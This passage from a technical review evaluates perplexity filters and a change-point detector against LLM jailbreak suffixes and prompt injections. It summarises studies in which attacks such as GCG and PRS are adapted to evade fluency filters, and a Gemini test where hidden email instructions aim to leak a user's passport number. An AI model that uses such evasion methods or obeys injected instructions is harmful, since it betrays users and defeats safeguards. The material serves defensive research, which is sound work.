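Lowering $\mu$ would reduce the slack, but setting the slack at 3.25 nats, halfway between ordinary text at 3 and the fluent suffix at 3.5, would require a $\mu$ of about −7.6, outside the range of −5 to 5 that Hu and colleagues searched. The assumed distribution would then have no real role, and the method would be a CUSUM test for a small rise in surprisal. With the noise assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 2.5 nats) and a threshold of 20 nats, Siegmund's formula gives about 50 tokens to detect the suffix and a false alarm every 170 tokens of ordinary text.

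This failure comes from the choice of $p_1$. Adding up evidence over neighbouring tokens is still sensible, but it requires a measurement that rises in a fluent suffix. Hu and colleagues warn that their method relies on adversarial text having high perplexity and may need changes if attackers generate it differently.

### What tests on one attack method can show

The detectors in these studies have very different sensitivities, but their results on GCG barely differ. After a 20-token request, the suffix at 8 nats would go undetected by both of Alon and Kamfonas's thresholds and by the default labelling method, but a windowed filter with a threshold of 1,000 could flag it. Because GCG suffixes are so improbable, all these methods detect them, and a score near 100% cannot show which method is more sensitive.

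The roughly 1,340 GCG suffixes in Alon and Kamfonas's data give a precise estimate of how often a detector catches the output of one program with its default settings. They are not independent examples of what attackers might do, so collecting more of them would not show how well the detector catches other attacks. Alon and Kamfonas note that a longer search or a different objective could change the perplexities, and Jain and colleagues had already added a fluency term to the search.

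The estimate is still useful when attackers run public code unchanged, which takes much less skill than designing a new search. A filter that stops them and uses little compute is worth having if its false alarms are tolerable. The results on benign prompts apply more widely than the attack results, because the share of ordinary prompts above a given threshold doesn't depend on the attack. Jain and colleagues' filters flagged 6% to 9% of instructions, and lowering the threshold to catch more fluent suffixes can only increase that share.

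By 2026, such tests used several attack methods, including GCG. GCG produced 200 of the 1,012 attacks in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's benchmark, and four other methods produced the rest.

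## Experiments on fluent attacks

Only some 20-token suffixes are improbable enough to trigger a perplexity filter, and the mathematics does not show whether the others can make a model comply. Jain and colleagues tested this in 2023 by optimizing the suffix both to lower its perplexity and to raise the probability of a harmful answer.

### Adding perplexity to the attacker's objective

The new objective was a weighted sum of two losses. The first is high when the model is unlikely to begin with an affirmative phrase, and the second is high when the suffix is improbable:

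$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

This is GCG at $\alpha=0$ and optimizes only for probable text at $\alpha=1$. Jain and colleagues tried several weights on 100 AdvBench requests. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The attacks at this weight succeeded only about as often as requests with no suffix, and larger weights lowered the success rate further. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter works even against an attacker who knows about it, at least with the optimizers available at the time.

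They then varied the suffix length, keeping the weight at 0.1 and the window at ten tokens. The last column below is the product of the other two rates.

| Suffix length | Attack success | Passed the windowed filter | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |

The 10-token suffix was both more effective and harder to detect than the 20-token suffix of the main experiment. This may be partly because a 10-token suffix usually straddles two chunks, so neither chunk consists entirely of suffix. The 5-token suffix should benefit from this even more, yet the filter caught it more often, perhaps because five tokens are too few for the search to find a suffix that is both effective and hard to detect.

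Jain and colleagues do not report how many suffixes both produced a harmful answer and passed the filter. For the 10-token suffix, the share could be anything from 0% to 32%. It is probably below 17%, because making a suffix effective conflicts with making it pass the filter. Some of the successes also needed no suffix, since Guanaco gave harmful answers to 31% of plain requests and Vicuna to 5%. Still, an attacker who can run the filter locally wastes only computing time on suffixes that fail. If one search in ten produced a usable suffix, the attack would take about ten times as much computing but would still be possible. The conclusion that the filter works is therefore well supported for 20-token suffixes and much less so for 10-token ones.

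Detection also depended on the optimizers being weak, and they have improved. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent starts from more than 30 existing search methods and designs, runs and refines new ones. These searches only try to make the model begin a particular answer, so their success does not show that stronger optimizers also produce fluent text. Testing that requires an experiment in which the attacks must meet a fluency limit.

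### A common limit on fluency

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues ran such an experiment in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They used a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it and ignores everything earlier. If $C(u,v)$ is the number of times that token $v$ follows token $u$ in a large body of text, and $C(u)$ is the number of times $u$ appears, then

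$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{C(u,v)}{C(u)}.$$

The bigram counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. Adding 1 to every pair's count keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. A prompt passes if the bigram perplexity of every eight-token window is below 38,276.

Such a model cannot tell whether a sentence makes sense, but the limit is the same whichever model is under attack, and checking it takes only a table lookup. Using longer sequences did not help, because so many were missing from the counts that ordinary text became harder to separate from GCG suffixes.

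Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of ten million windows of ordinary text, held out from the counts, passed the filter. They then checked it on 27,630 whole instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and again 99.9% passed. These instructions average only about 30 tokens, so the filter would probably reject a larger share of long documents.

The threshold suits English better than many other languages. The filter rejected one of 300 harmful requests in English, but 29% of them in German translation, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean.

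The experiment covered five attacks on ten open models, with 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GCG and BEAST add a suffix to the request. PRS, an attack based on random search, optimizes a suffix inside a ready-made template that surrounds the request. AutoDAN, in the version by Liu and colleagues, places its text before the request. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. Boreiko and colleagues first ran the attacks without constraints and applied the filter to the resulting prompts. Then they changed each attack to search only for prompts that pass the filter.

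| Attack | Success with no limit | Same prompts after filtering | Search adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Once the searches took the limit into account, PRS and GCG, the two strongest attacks, recovered most of their success and again did better than the attacks designed for fluency. A defender who saw only the middle column would wrongly conclude that the filter had eliminated PRS and GCG and that only the fluent attacks still mattered. A test on fixed prompts can therefore overstate the filter's strength and rank the attacks in the wrong order.

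The averages combine models with very different success rates. Adapted PRS succeeded on 45% of requests with Gemma-7B, 63% with Llama-2-7B and 96% with Llama-3.1-8B. The template also contributes to PRS's success, so these rates don't measure the effect of the suffix alone. The program that judged the answers agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 2,000 but missed 18% of the harmful answers, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

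### How fluent the adapted suffixes are

The threshold of 38,276 is loose, since a uniform guess over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens has a perplexity of only 32,000. Random tokens would still fail, because most random pairs never occur in real text and have a bigram perplexity far above the threshold. But a string of common words in no sensible order can pass, and the adapted PRS suffix that the paper prints is more or less such a string.

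Llama 2's own probabilities confirm that these suffixes pass the bigram filter but still have high perplexity, which is what an ordinary perplexity filter measures. For PRS on Llama-2-7B, adapting to the limit lowered the median perplexity in eight-token windows from about 784,000 to 56,000. The lower figure corresponds to 10.9 nats per token, well above the 8 nats of the gibberish suffix in the earlier examples.

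Boreiko and colleagues therefore also adapted PRS to filters that use Llama 2's own perplexity. They again set each threshold to pass 99.9% of benign text, which gave 5,000 for a windowed filter and 15,900 for a whole-prompt filter. They attacked Llama-2-7B with 50 of the requests.

| Filter | Success of adapted PRS | Median computation per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $3.4\times10^{16}$ operations |
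| Bigram | 62% | $5.2\times10^{16}$ |
| Windowed perplexity | 62% | $2.3\times10^{17}$ |

All the prompts adapted to the windowed filter also passed the whole-prompt filter. With Llama 2's probabilities, the attack took about seven times as much computation as it did without a filter, but it succeeded at least as often as it did against the simple bigram filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the extra computation could give defenders a false sense of security, because a test with a fixed limit on computation may end before the search finds anything. With only 50 requests, though, a rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

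Jain and colleagues found that a windowed filter nearly defeated the attack, but most attacks got past Boreiko and colleagues' filter. Better optimization explains part of the difference, but the second filter was also less strict. It was meant to flag about 0.1% of ordinary instructions, while Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged 9%. A window must average 8.5 nats per token to reach a perplexity of 5,000, so the 8-nat gibberish suffix would pass.

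A tighter limit greatly reduces attack success. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the bigram threshold until only 95% of ordinary windows passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But a filter that fails 5% of ordinary windows could reject a much larger share of long prompts, and Boreiko and colleagues doubt that users would accept so many rejections. How often attacks succeed under a perplexity limit thus depends largely on how many false alarms the service can tolerate.

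### Attacks that start from readable text

Other experiments use attacks whose text reads naturally from the start. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests a suffix attack and a fluent attack against the same windowed filter. The filter cut the suffix attack's success rate from 32% to zero. The fluent attack succeeded 74% of the time without the filter and 72% with it, while plain requests succeeded 7% of the time. The two-point drop is uncertain because the grading model refused to grade some answers. Depending on how one counts those answers, the fluent attack's success rate is between 66% and 75% without the filter and between 65% and 75% with it.

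This should worry a defender, because the fluent attack succeeded more often than the suffix attack and the filter missed nearly all of it. Attacks that evade a filter don't always succeed, however. In *SelfGrader* (2026), a perplexity filter for Llama-3-8B let through every AutoDAN prompt, but AutoDAN succeeded only 2% of the time even without a defence. The filter also let through 62% of GCG prompts and reduced GCG's success rate only from 13% to 10%. The near-perfect detection of GCG in 2023 evidently doesn't carry over to every filter and threshold.

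*LatentBreak* (2025) reports almost the opposite result for AutoDAN. Its filter, which uses ten-token windows and a threshold that allows a false positive rate of about 0.5%, reduced the success of AutoDAN, GCG and two other attacks to nearly zero against several open models. An AutoDAN prompt may read well overall and still contain a short passage improbable enough for a strict windowed filter to flag. Whether a prompt passes therefore depends on its least probable passage and the threshold. LatentBreak's own attack, which rewords the request without adding a suffix, kept much of its success under the same filter.

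### Unreadable and readable instructions in Gemini's email

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* has the clearest comparison of readable and unreadable attack text, although the attacks are not jailbreak suffixes. The attacker hides instructions in an email that the user asks Gemini to summarize. The attack succeeds if Gemini then sends the attacker private information, such as the user's passport number. In an attack called Beam Search, the hidden text ends in unreadable tokens, much like a GCG suffix. The other two attacks, Actor Critic and TAP, use a language model to write instructions in ordinary prose.

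The filter examined only the retrieved email, and its threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1%. These were the shares of malicious emails that it detected:

| Attack | Kind of text | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | unreadable | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | readable | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind had expected this. It says the method should work only on text that people cannot interpret, and that the threshold and window length both need tuning. A window of 20 tokens, twice the length Jain and colleagues preferred, gave the best trade-off in its data. The benign examples were spam emails, so the 1% figure may not hold for business or personal mail.

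The detection rates for Beam Search are also imprecise. A rate of 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16, which suggests a small sample. With 16 malicious emails, the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 86%.

An attacker can reuse any text that gets through a filter, so detecting 70% of the attacker's texts offers less protection than it may seem. Google DeepMind therefore measured how often the best text from each attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in a calendar version of the task. Without a filter, the best Beam Search text succeeded in 98.6% of test conversations. With a perplexity filter at a 1% false positive rate, the best text still succeeded in 97.8%, even though the search did not take the filter into account. For TAP, the success rates were 100% without the filter and 99.8% with it.

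Attacks optimized with the filter in place succeeded less often, at 68% for Beam Search and 62% for TAP. Google DeepMind suspects that some defences make the search harder without making the model safer against texts found by searching on the undefended model. An attacker would use those texts, so the higher success rates, from attacks optimized without the filter, are the relevant ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* thus shows that adapting an attack to a defence does not always produce the strongest test of that defence.

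*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often when strings were optimized to pass the perplexity filter. The filter detected none of the original readable instructions. Strings optimized without accounting for the filter succeeded 24% of the time on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and 22% on one built on Llama-3-8B. Strings optimized to pass it succeeded 76% and 61% of the time, respectively.

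Training can also reduce the need for a filter against unreadable text. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these attacks, and Beam Search's success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% in one email task and from 98.6% to zero in the calendar task. TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email task but only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar task. For a model trained this way, a perplexity filter mostly guards against an attack that already rarely works, and it misses the readable attack that remains a serious threat.

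### Jailbreaks with no suffix

In a 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. None of the jailbreaks triggered the perplexity detector.

Even with no detections in 100 prompts, the true detection rate could be as high as about 3%. Based on each model's success rate, Granite 4.1 accounted for 260 of the 346 successful jailbreaks and Phi-4 for 55. Two of the other models had none.

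The comparison with undefended models is noisy. Gemma 4 answered none of the prompts harmfully without a defence and 5% with the perplexity filter, but the filter never fired, so it cannot have caused the difference. Although the perplexity score filtered nothing, a separate heuristic based on token ratios filtered 803 records in that part of the test.

These prompts have no suffix, because the story that persuades the model runs through the whole text, so none of these results are evidence about fluent suffixes. Another defence in the audit deleted text from the end of each prompt and checked what was left. The jailbreaks succeeded 13.16% of the time whether the defence deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. If the attack had depended on a suffix, deleting it should have exposed the plain harmful request.

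A change-point detector therefore has no boundary to locate in these prompts. It could still raise an alarm if the whole story had higher entropy than the system prompt, but a harmless story in the same style could do the same. The audit is evidence against using perplexity as a general defence against jailbreaks, and a change-point detector would also have to be paired with a separate defence against such prompts.

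The same distinction applies to several attacks that researchers describe as fluent. PAIR and LatentBreak rewrite the request, so they too lack a boundary. In the version of AutoDAN that Boreiko and colleagues tested, the optimized text comes first, so any change would occur where the request begins. Of the five attacks they tested, only GCG and BEAST simply append a suffix to the request. BEAST is the one designed for fluency, and filtering its prompts lowered its success rate only from 10% to 9%.

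## Experiments on prompts matched for perplexity

A detector can do well on fluent attacks merely because the benign prompts in the test are easier to predict. Alshaalan and Rodrigues removed this advantage in their main test of CPD Online by choosing benign prompts with roughly the same whole-prompt perplexity as the fluent attacks. A detector that still separates the two groups must be using something other than whole-prompt perplexity.

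### The benchmark

The 1,012 attacks come from five families: 312 from AdvPrompter, 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA, and 100 from BEAST. The benchmark classifies them all as suffix attacks, although the version of AutoDAN-HGA that Boreiko and colleagues tested places its text before the request. The 1,012 benign prompts come from TyDiQA, a public collection of questions in many languages, and OpenOrca, a public collection of reasoning tasks supplemented with answers from GPT models.

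Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe the matching procedure in detail for a smaller, separate dataset. They divided the logarithm of perplexity into 70 bins, counted the AutoDAN and AdvPrompter attacks in each, and sampled benign prompts in the same proportions, so a bin with 4% of these attacks should also have about 4% of the benign prompts.

Whole-prompt perplexity cannot separate attacks from benign prompts when the two are matched for perplexity. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models tested, and its F1 was 0.67 on all of them, which is what a filter gets by flagging every prompt. Because of the matching, this benchmark cannot measure how often whole-prompt perplexity fails on natural traffic. Ordinary users' prompts might be easier to predict than fluent attacks, in which case the filter would do better than chance.

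Surprisingly, the GCG attacks did not raise these values, even though they make up a fifth of the attacks and had far higher perplexity than most ordinary text in the 2023 experiments. If every GCG prompt had scored above every benign prompt, the other four families would need an AUROC of only 0.33 to 0.39 to produce the observed totals. Either attacks from those families are usually more predictable than the benign prompts, or the GCG prompts overlap with the benign ones much more than they did in 2023. The second explanation is plausible if many of the benign questions are in languages that the models predict poorly.

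The procedure matches prompts for perplexity but not length. CPD Online uses zero slack, so its highest sum tends to grow with the number of tokens even on ordinary text. If the attacks are longer than the benign prompts, some of the detector's success is due to length, and if they are shorter, the benchmark understates how well the detector works. Windowed filters have a similar problem. Scoring every prompt by its token count alone would show how much length contributes.

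### Results on six models

Alshaalan and Rodrigues used five-fold cross-validation, with the same proportion of attacks in each fold. They chose the threshold that maximized F1 on four folds, measured performance on the fifth, and repeated this until each fold had served once as the test set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five folds.

| Model | Best window | F1, windowed | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, windowed | AUROC, CPD Online |
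|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15 tokens | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.05 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10 tokens | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 token | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.11 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 tokens | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.85 ± 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 token | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.07 |
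| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 tokens | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.08 |

The windowed filter uses whichever of five window lengths had the highest F1 on the test folds. Choosing the length after seeing the test results gives the filter a small advantage over CPD Online.

CPD Online has an average F1 of 0.81 across the six models, compared with 0.77 for the best windowed filter. The difference is largest on LLaMA-2-7B, where the filter's F1 is 0.67, but even there CPD Online's F1 is less than halfway between 0.67 and a perfect score of 1.

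On Vicuna-7B the two are practically tied. CPD Online's F1 is 0.001 higher and its AUROC is 0.03 lower. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that entropy varies less on benign prompts with this model, which they think makes a single very improbable token informative enough.

Several of the other margins are small compared with the variation between folds. On Vicuna-13B, the margin is 0.03 and CPD Online's standard deviation is 0.11. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give the spread for each detector separately but not the spread of the difference between them, which would be the most informative figure because a fold with difficult attacks may lower both scores. Treating all the results as independent gives a margin of about 3.6 standard errors on LLaMA-2-7B, 1.9 on LLaMA-2-13B, and roughly 1 or less on the other four models. CPD Online never has the lower F1, which is some evidence in its favor, but weaker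 evidence than six separate confirmations because the models belong to three families and Vicuna is itself a fine-tuned LLaMA.

The variation between folds is also larger than chance would explain. Each test fold contains about 202 attacks and 202 benign prompts. For a detector as accurate as CPD Online on LLaMA-2-7B, random sampling would produce a standard deviation of about 0.02 in F1, but the observed values are 0.04 to 0.11. Unstable thresholds can't fully explain this, because AUROC does not use a threshold and varies just as much. The folds probably contain different mixes of prompts. For example, one might have more attacks from a family that CPD Online often misses. Its accuracy in practice therefore probably depends heavily on which attacks people use.

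On Qwen2.5-7B, the one-token filter, which uses only the highest surprisal of any token in the prompt, has the same AUROC as CPD Online (0.91) and varies much less between folds. Matching had equalized the average surprisal of the fluent attacks and the benign prompts, so the attacks must usually contain at least one token with higher surprisal than any token in a typical benign prompt.

### Where the alarms fall

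Alshaalan and Rodrigues also checked where in the prompt each detector raised its alarms on LLaMA-2-7B. They report that 79.6% of CPD Online's alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters.

These are percentages of flagged prompts, each of which belongs to exactly one category. An attack counts as "in the suffix" if the detector raised an alarm there and none earlier. It counts as "before and in" if a window straddled the start of the suffix, or if the detector raised separate alarms on both sides of the start. Flagged benign prompts are a separate category and are included in the total. The last column below excludes them and gives the share of flagged attacks whose alarms were all inside the suffix.

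| Detector | Before the suffix | Before and in | In the suffix | Benign prompt | In the suffix, flagged attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD Online | 0% | 0% | 79.6% | 20.5% | 100% |
| 1-token window | 1.6% | 12.9% | 46.3% | 39.3% | 76% |
| 5-token window | 0.1% | 23.0% | 39.5% | 37.4% | 63% |
| 10-token window | 0% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 40% |
| 15-token window | 0% | 27.6% | 38.7% | 33.7% | 58% |
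| 20-token window | 0% | 37.9% | 17.0% | 45.1% | 31% |

For CPD Online, the 79.6% is its precision, because every flagged attack had its alarms in the suffix. The remaining 20.5% are false alarms on benign prompts. The windowed filters' shares are low both because they localize attacks poorly and because they often raise false alarms. Excluding the benign prompts narrows the gap between CPD Online and the one-token filter from 33 percentage points to 24.

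The definition also puts long windows at a disadvantage. An alarm from CPD Online covers a single token, while an alarm from a 20-token window covers the whole window and will usually straddle the start of a suffix unless the window starts there too. Such an alarm still shows the defender roughly where the suffix is.

A slow detector does well on this measure. Because the suffix comes at the end, a rule that always waited until the last token to raise an alarm would also place 100% of its attack alarms inside the suffix, without having located it. CPD Online is slow because a short request can rarely reach its high threshold by itself. A proper test of localization would measure the distance between the estimated and true start of the suffix, but these percentages only describe where the alarm was raised.

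On LLaMA-2-7B, CPD Online raised no alarms before the suffix, so none of the harmful requests reached the threshold on its own. This matters because the benign half of the benchmark consists of ordinary questions and tasks rather than harmful requests without suffixes, so the detector could have been reacting to the harmful requests.

The conference poster by Alshaalan and Rodrigues gives different results for the one-token window, with 62% of alarms in the suffix and 31% on benign prompts. If F1 is nearly the same over a range of thresholds, a small change in the data or tuning could lead to a quite different threshold, which might explain the discrepancy. With the poster's numbers, the one-token filter places about 90% of its attack alarms entirely inside the suffix, and CPD Online's advantage over it is modest.

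When Alshaalan and Rodrigues repeated the analysis with thresholds that flagged about 10% of benign prompts, CPD Online's alarms stayed concentrated in the suffix, and many of the windowed filters' alarms still straddled the start of the suffix.

### How many benign prompts CPD Online flags

The results for LLaMA-2-7B do not include a false positive rate at the threshold that maximizes F1, but one can calculate it from the precision $P$ and the F1. Solving the formula for F1 gives the recall $R$:

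$$R = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1} = \frac{0.818 \times 0.7955}{1.591 - 0.818} \approx 0.84.$$

With equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, the false positive rate is

$$R\,\frac{1-P}{P} = 0.84 \times \frac{0.2045}{0.7955} \approx 0.22.$$

CPD Online catches about 850 of the 1,012 attacks and flags about 220 of the 1,012 benign prompts, a false positive rate of 22%. These figures are estimates because the F1 is an average over folds with separate thresholds, while the precision comes from one threshold for all the data. A small change in F1 would hardly affect the false positive rate, which is still 22% at an F1 of 0.83. In the smaller matched dataset, Alshaalan and Rodrigues directly measured a rate of 29% on the same model.

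The same calculation for the 15-token window, the best windowed filter on this model, gives a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 42%. CPD Online therefore catches about as many attacks with half as many false alarms, which describes its advantage more usefully than the 0.08 difference in F1.

A rate of 22% is still far too high for a service that refuses every flagged prompt. Jain and colleagues considered a loss of about 9% untenable, though the two figures are not directly comparable, because Jain and colleagues used ordinary instructions and the benign prompts here were chosen to resemble attacks in perplexity. The threshold also maximizes F1 on data in which half the prompts are attacks, so it allows many more false alarms than a service with few attacks would tolerate. A defender would raise the threshold and accept lower recall.

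### Benign prompts with higher perplexity

To see how the detectors handle benign text with higher perplexity than the fluent attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues doubled and tripled the target perplexities for the benign prompts and sampled new prompts to match. This raised the target mean surprisal by 0.7 and 1.1 nats per token, respectively. They left the attacks unchanged.

The first version of this test used the smaller dataset, with 724 attacks from GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter and between 765 and 790 benign prompts. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B, with the 15-token window for comparison:

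| Benign perplexity | Detector | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matched | CPD Online | 0.84 | 84% | 29% |
| matched | windowed | 0.81 | 82% | 37% |
| doubled | CPD Online | 0.89 | 83% | 20% |
| doubled | windowed | 0.73 | 80% | 49% |
| tripled | CPD Online | 0.90 | 84% | 18% |
| tripled | windowed | 0.67 | 100% | 99% |

The windowed filter gets steadily worse, as expected when its measurement rises for benign prompts and stays the same for attacks. The 99% false positive rate exaggerates the decline because the threshold was chosen by F1. The AUROC of 0.67 is still well above chance. With a threshold set for 10% false positives, the filter would miss many attacks instead of flagging nearly every benign prompt.

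CPD Online improves, which is more surprising. Alshaalan and Rodrigues argue that the entropy of a benign prompt stays steady even when its perplexity is high, while a suffix changes it abruptly. That would explain why CPD Online does not get worse, but it is less clear why higher perplexity should make benign prompts easier to distinguish from attacks.

Length could be part of the reason, since sampling for higher perplexity may have selected shorter prompts. CPD Online would raise fewer false alarms on shorter prompts even if entropy behaved no differently. A change in the mix of languages could also have contributed. Repeating the test with benign prompts matched for length and language would show whether either factor explains the result.

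On the main benchmark, with all six models and five attack families, the changes were much smaller:

| Benign perplexity | F1, windowed | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, windowed | AUROC, CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matched | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.870 |
| doubled | 0.751 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.880 |
| tripled | 0.744 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.884 |

CPD Online's average F1 margin over the windowed filters doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, mostly because the windowed filters get worse. CPD Online's F1 barely changes, and falls slightly on the two Vicuna models. The best windowed filter for each model loses only 0.03 in F1 here, so the collapse in the smaller dataset is not representative.

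Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that they retuned the thresholds at each level of perplexity. Their tests therefore measure how well a detector can separate the two groups after recalibration, not how it performs when a service keeps its threshold and its users start to send different text.

### Comparison with single-pass detection

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents another detector that avoids running a second language model, Single Pass Detection (SPD). CPD Online measures uncertainty within the prompt, while SPD examines the beginning of the model's answer. It records the negative log probabilities of the fifty most probable tokens at each of the first five output positions. A support vector machine trained on labelled examples then uses these 250 numbers to classify the prompt as an attack or benign.

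SPD is based on the idea that a successful attack changes the model's response in a detectable way. After a benign prompt, the model usually has one or two strong candidates for its first word. After an attack, Candogan and colleagues found that more candidates had substantial probability, so the entropy was higher. SPD doesn't depend on the prompt having a suffix, so it can also detect jailbreaks that rewrite the whole request. On Vicuna-13B, it caught 79% of the prompts from PAIR, one such attack, but also flagged about 12% of benign prompts.

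Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared the two detectors on two other datasets, and not on the matched benchmark:

| Data | F1, CPD Online | F1, SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier LLaMA-2-7B dataset, five-fold cross-validation | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
| SPD's published attack data | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The first difference is smaller than the standard deviations. The second is larger but hard to interpret. Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not name the model used for this row, and Candogan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.99 for SPD on Llama 2 and 0.91 on Vicuna-13B. The 0.90 in the table is close to the Vicuna result and far below the Llama 2 result. If the model was Vicuna, CPD Online did considerably better than SPD. If it was Llama 2, the published version of SPD performed much worse than its developers found, and no conclusion can be drawn without knowing why. CPD Online also had its threshold tuned on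 half of the test collection, whereas SPD came already trained. Alshaalan and Rodrigues present the comparison only as supporting evidence and leave a full one to future work.

CPD Online's own change from 0.82 to 0.98 is more informative. SPD's test data for Llama 2 had 800 GCG attacks and 300 from AutoDAN-HGA. Its benign prompts came from AlpacaEval and QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and were not matched for perplexity. In Candogan and colleagues' tests on these data, a whole-prompt perplexity filter caught 98.6% of the GCG attacks and none of the AutoDAN ones, for an F1 of 0.82. Its F1 on the matched benchmark is 0.67. The choice of test data changes a detector's F1 by about 0.15, nearly twice CPD Online's largest margin over a windowed filter, so F1 scores from different papers are weak evidence of which detector is better.

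### Newer models

The benchmark's models date from 2023 (LLaMA-2 and Vicuna) and 2024 (Qwen2.5), and the largest has 14 billion parameters. As of December 2026, no test of CPD Online on a newer model appears to have been published. CPD Online and the windowed filters both have their highest F1 on Qwen2.5, the newest family in the benchmark, but the margin between them on Qwen2.5-7B is only about 0.03.

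In the nearest related experiment, Nikolenko and colleagues measured entropy in plain harmful requests, without suffixes, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. One of their measures, Kendall's tau, compares every pair of positions in a prompt to determine how consistently entropy rises or falls through it. In a middle layer, it separated harmful requests from benign prompts with an average AUROC of 0.80 on Llama, 0.75 on Qwen3 and 0.80 on Gemma. In the final layer, which produces the probabilities that CPD Online uses, the averages were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.46. If suffixes behave similarly, a detector for some newer models might do better with entropies from a middle layer, but nobody seems to have tried this with a change-point detector.

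Their results also depended heavily on which benign prompts they used. Their best measure on Llama and Qwen3, the share of token-to-token changes that go in the expected direction, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on both models with ordinary benign prompts. With harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, it fell to 0.35, so the measure usually rated the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's benchmark controls for perplexity but has no benign prompts of this kind, so CPD Online's false positive rate on them is unknown even for the older models.

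## Ablations and held-out attacks

CPD Online differs from a windowed perplexity filter in two ways. It measures entropy instead of surprisal, and it accumulates the measurements instead of averaging them over a window. Either difference could explain its higher F1 on the matched benchmark. An *ablation*, an experiment that changes one component at a time, can separate their effects.

### Accumulation matters more than entropy

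Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran all four combinations on LLaMA-2-7B with zero slack. In the versions without accumulation, they applied the threshold to the highest single value in the prompt.

| Measurement | F1, single token | F1, CUSUM | AUROC, single token | AUROC, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.734 | 0.874 | 0.783 | 0.918 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.699 | 0.818 | 0.706 | 0.878 |

Accumulation raises F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. Replacing surprisal with entropy lowers F1 in both columns. On this model, CPD Online's advantage therefore comes from CUSUM, and it would be larger with surprisal, the quantity behind perplexity. Longer windows hardly improve F1 for surprisal; the best reaches 0.737. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give no results for longer windows of entropy, which might do better than a single token.

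Whole-prompt perplexity cannot separate attacks from benign prompts on this benchmark, but CUSUM can, because it depends on the order of the surprisals as well as their values. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens with a standardized surprisal of −0.5 and ten with 1. The average is 0.25 in any order. The CUSUM statistic reaches 10 if the ten high values come last, as they might with an adversarial suffix, but only 5.5 if low and high values alternate.

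Surprisal probably does better than entropy on some fluent attacks, as well as on GCG attacks, whose tokens are very improbable. GCG attacks make up only a fifth of the total, so if they accounted for the whole difference in AUROC, entropy's AUROC on GCG prompts would have to be 0.80 or less. That seems unlikely, because the entropy sum rises faster on GCG suffixes than on fluent ones.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep entropy because, they say, it allows a baseline computed from the system prompt with the median and MAD, and surprisal does not. The arithmetic would work for surprisal as well, since every token of the system prompt has one. A better argument for entropy is that surprisal is noisier. If a text follows the model's own probabilities, then

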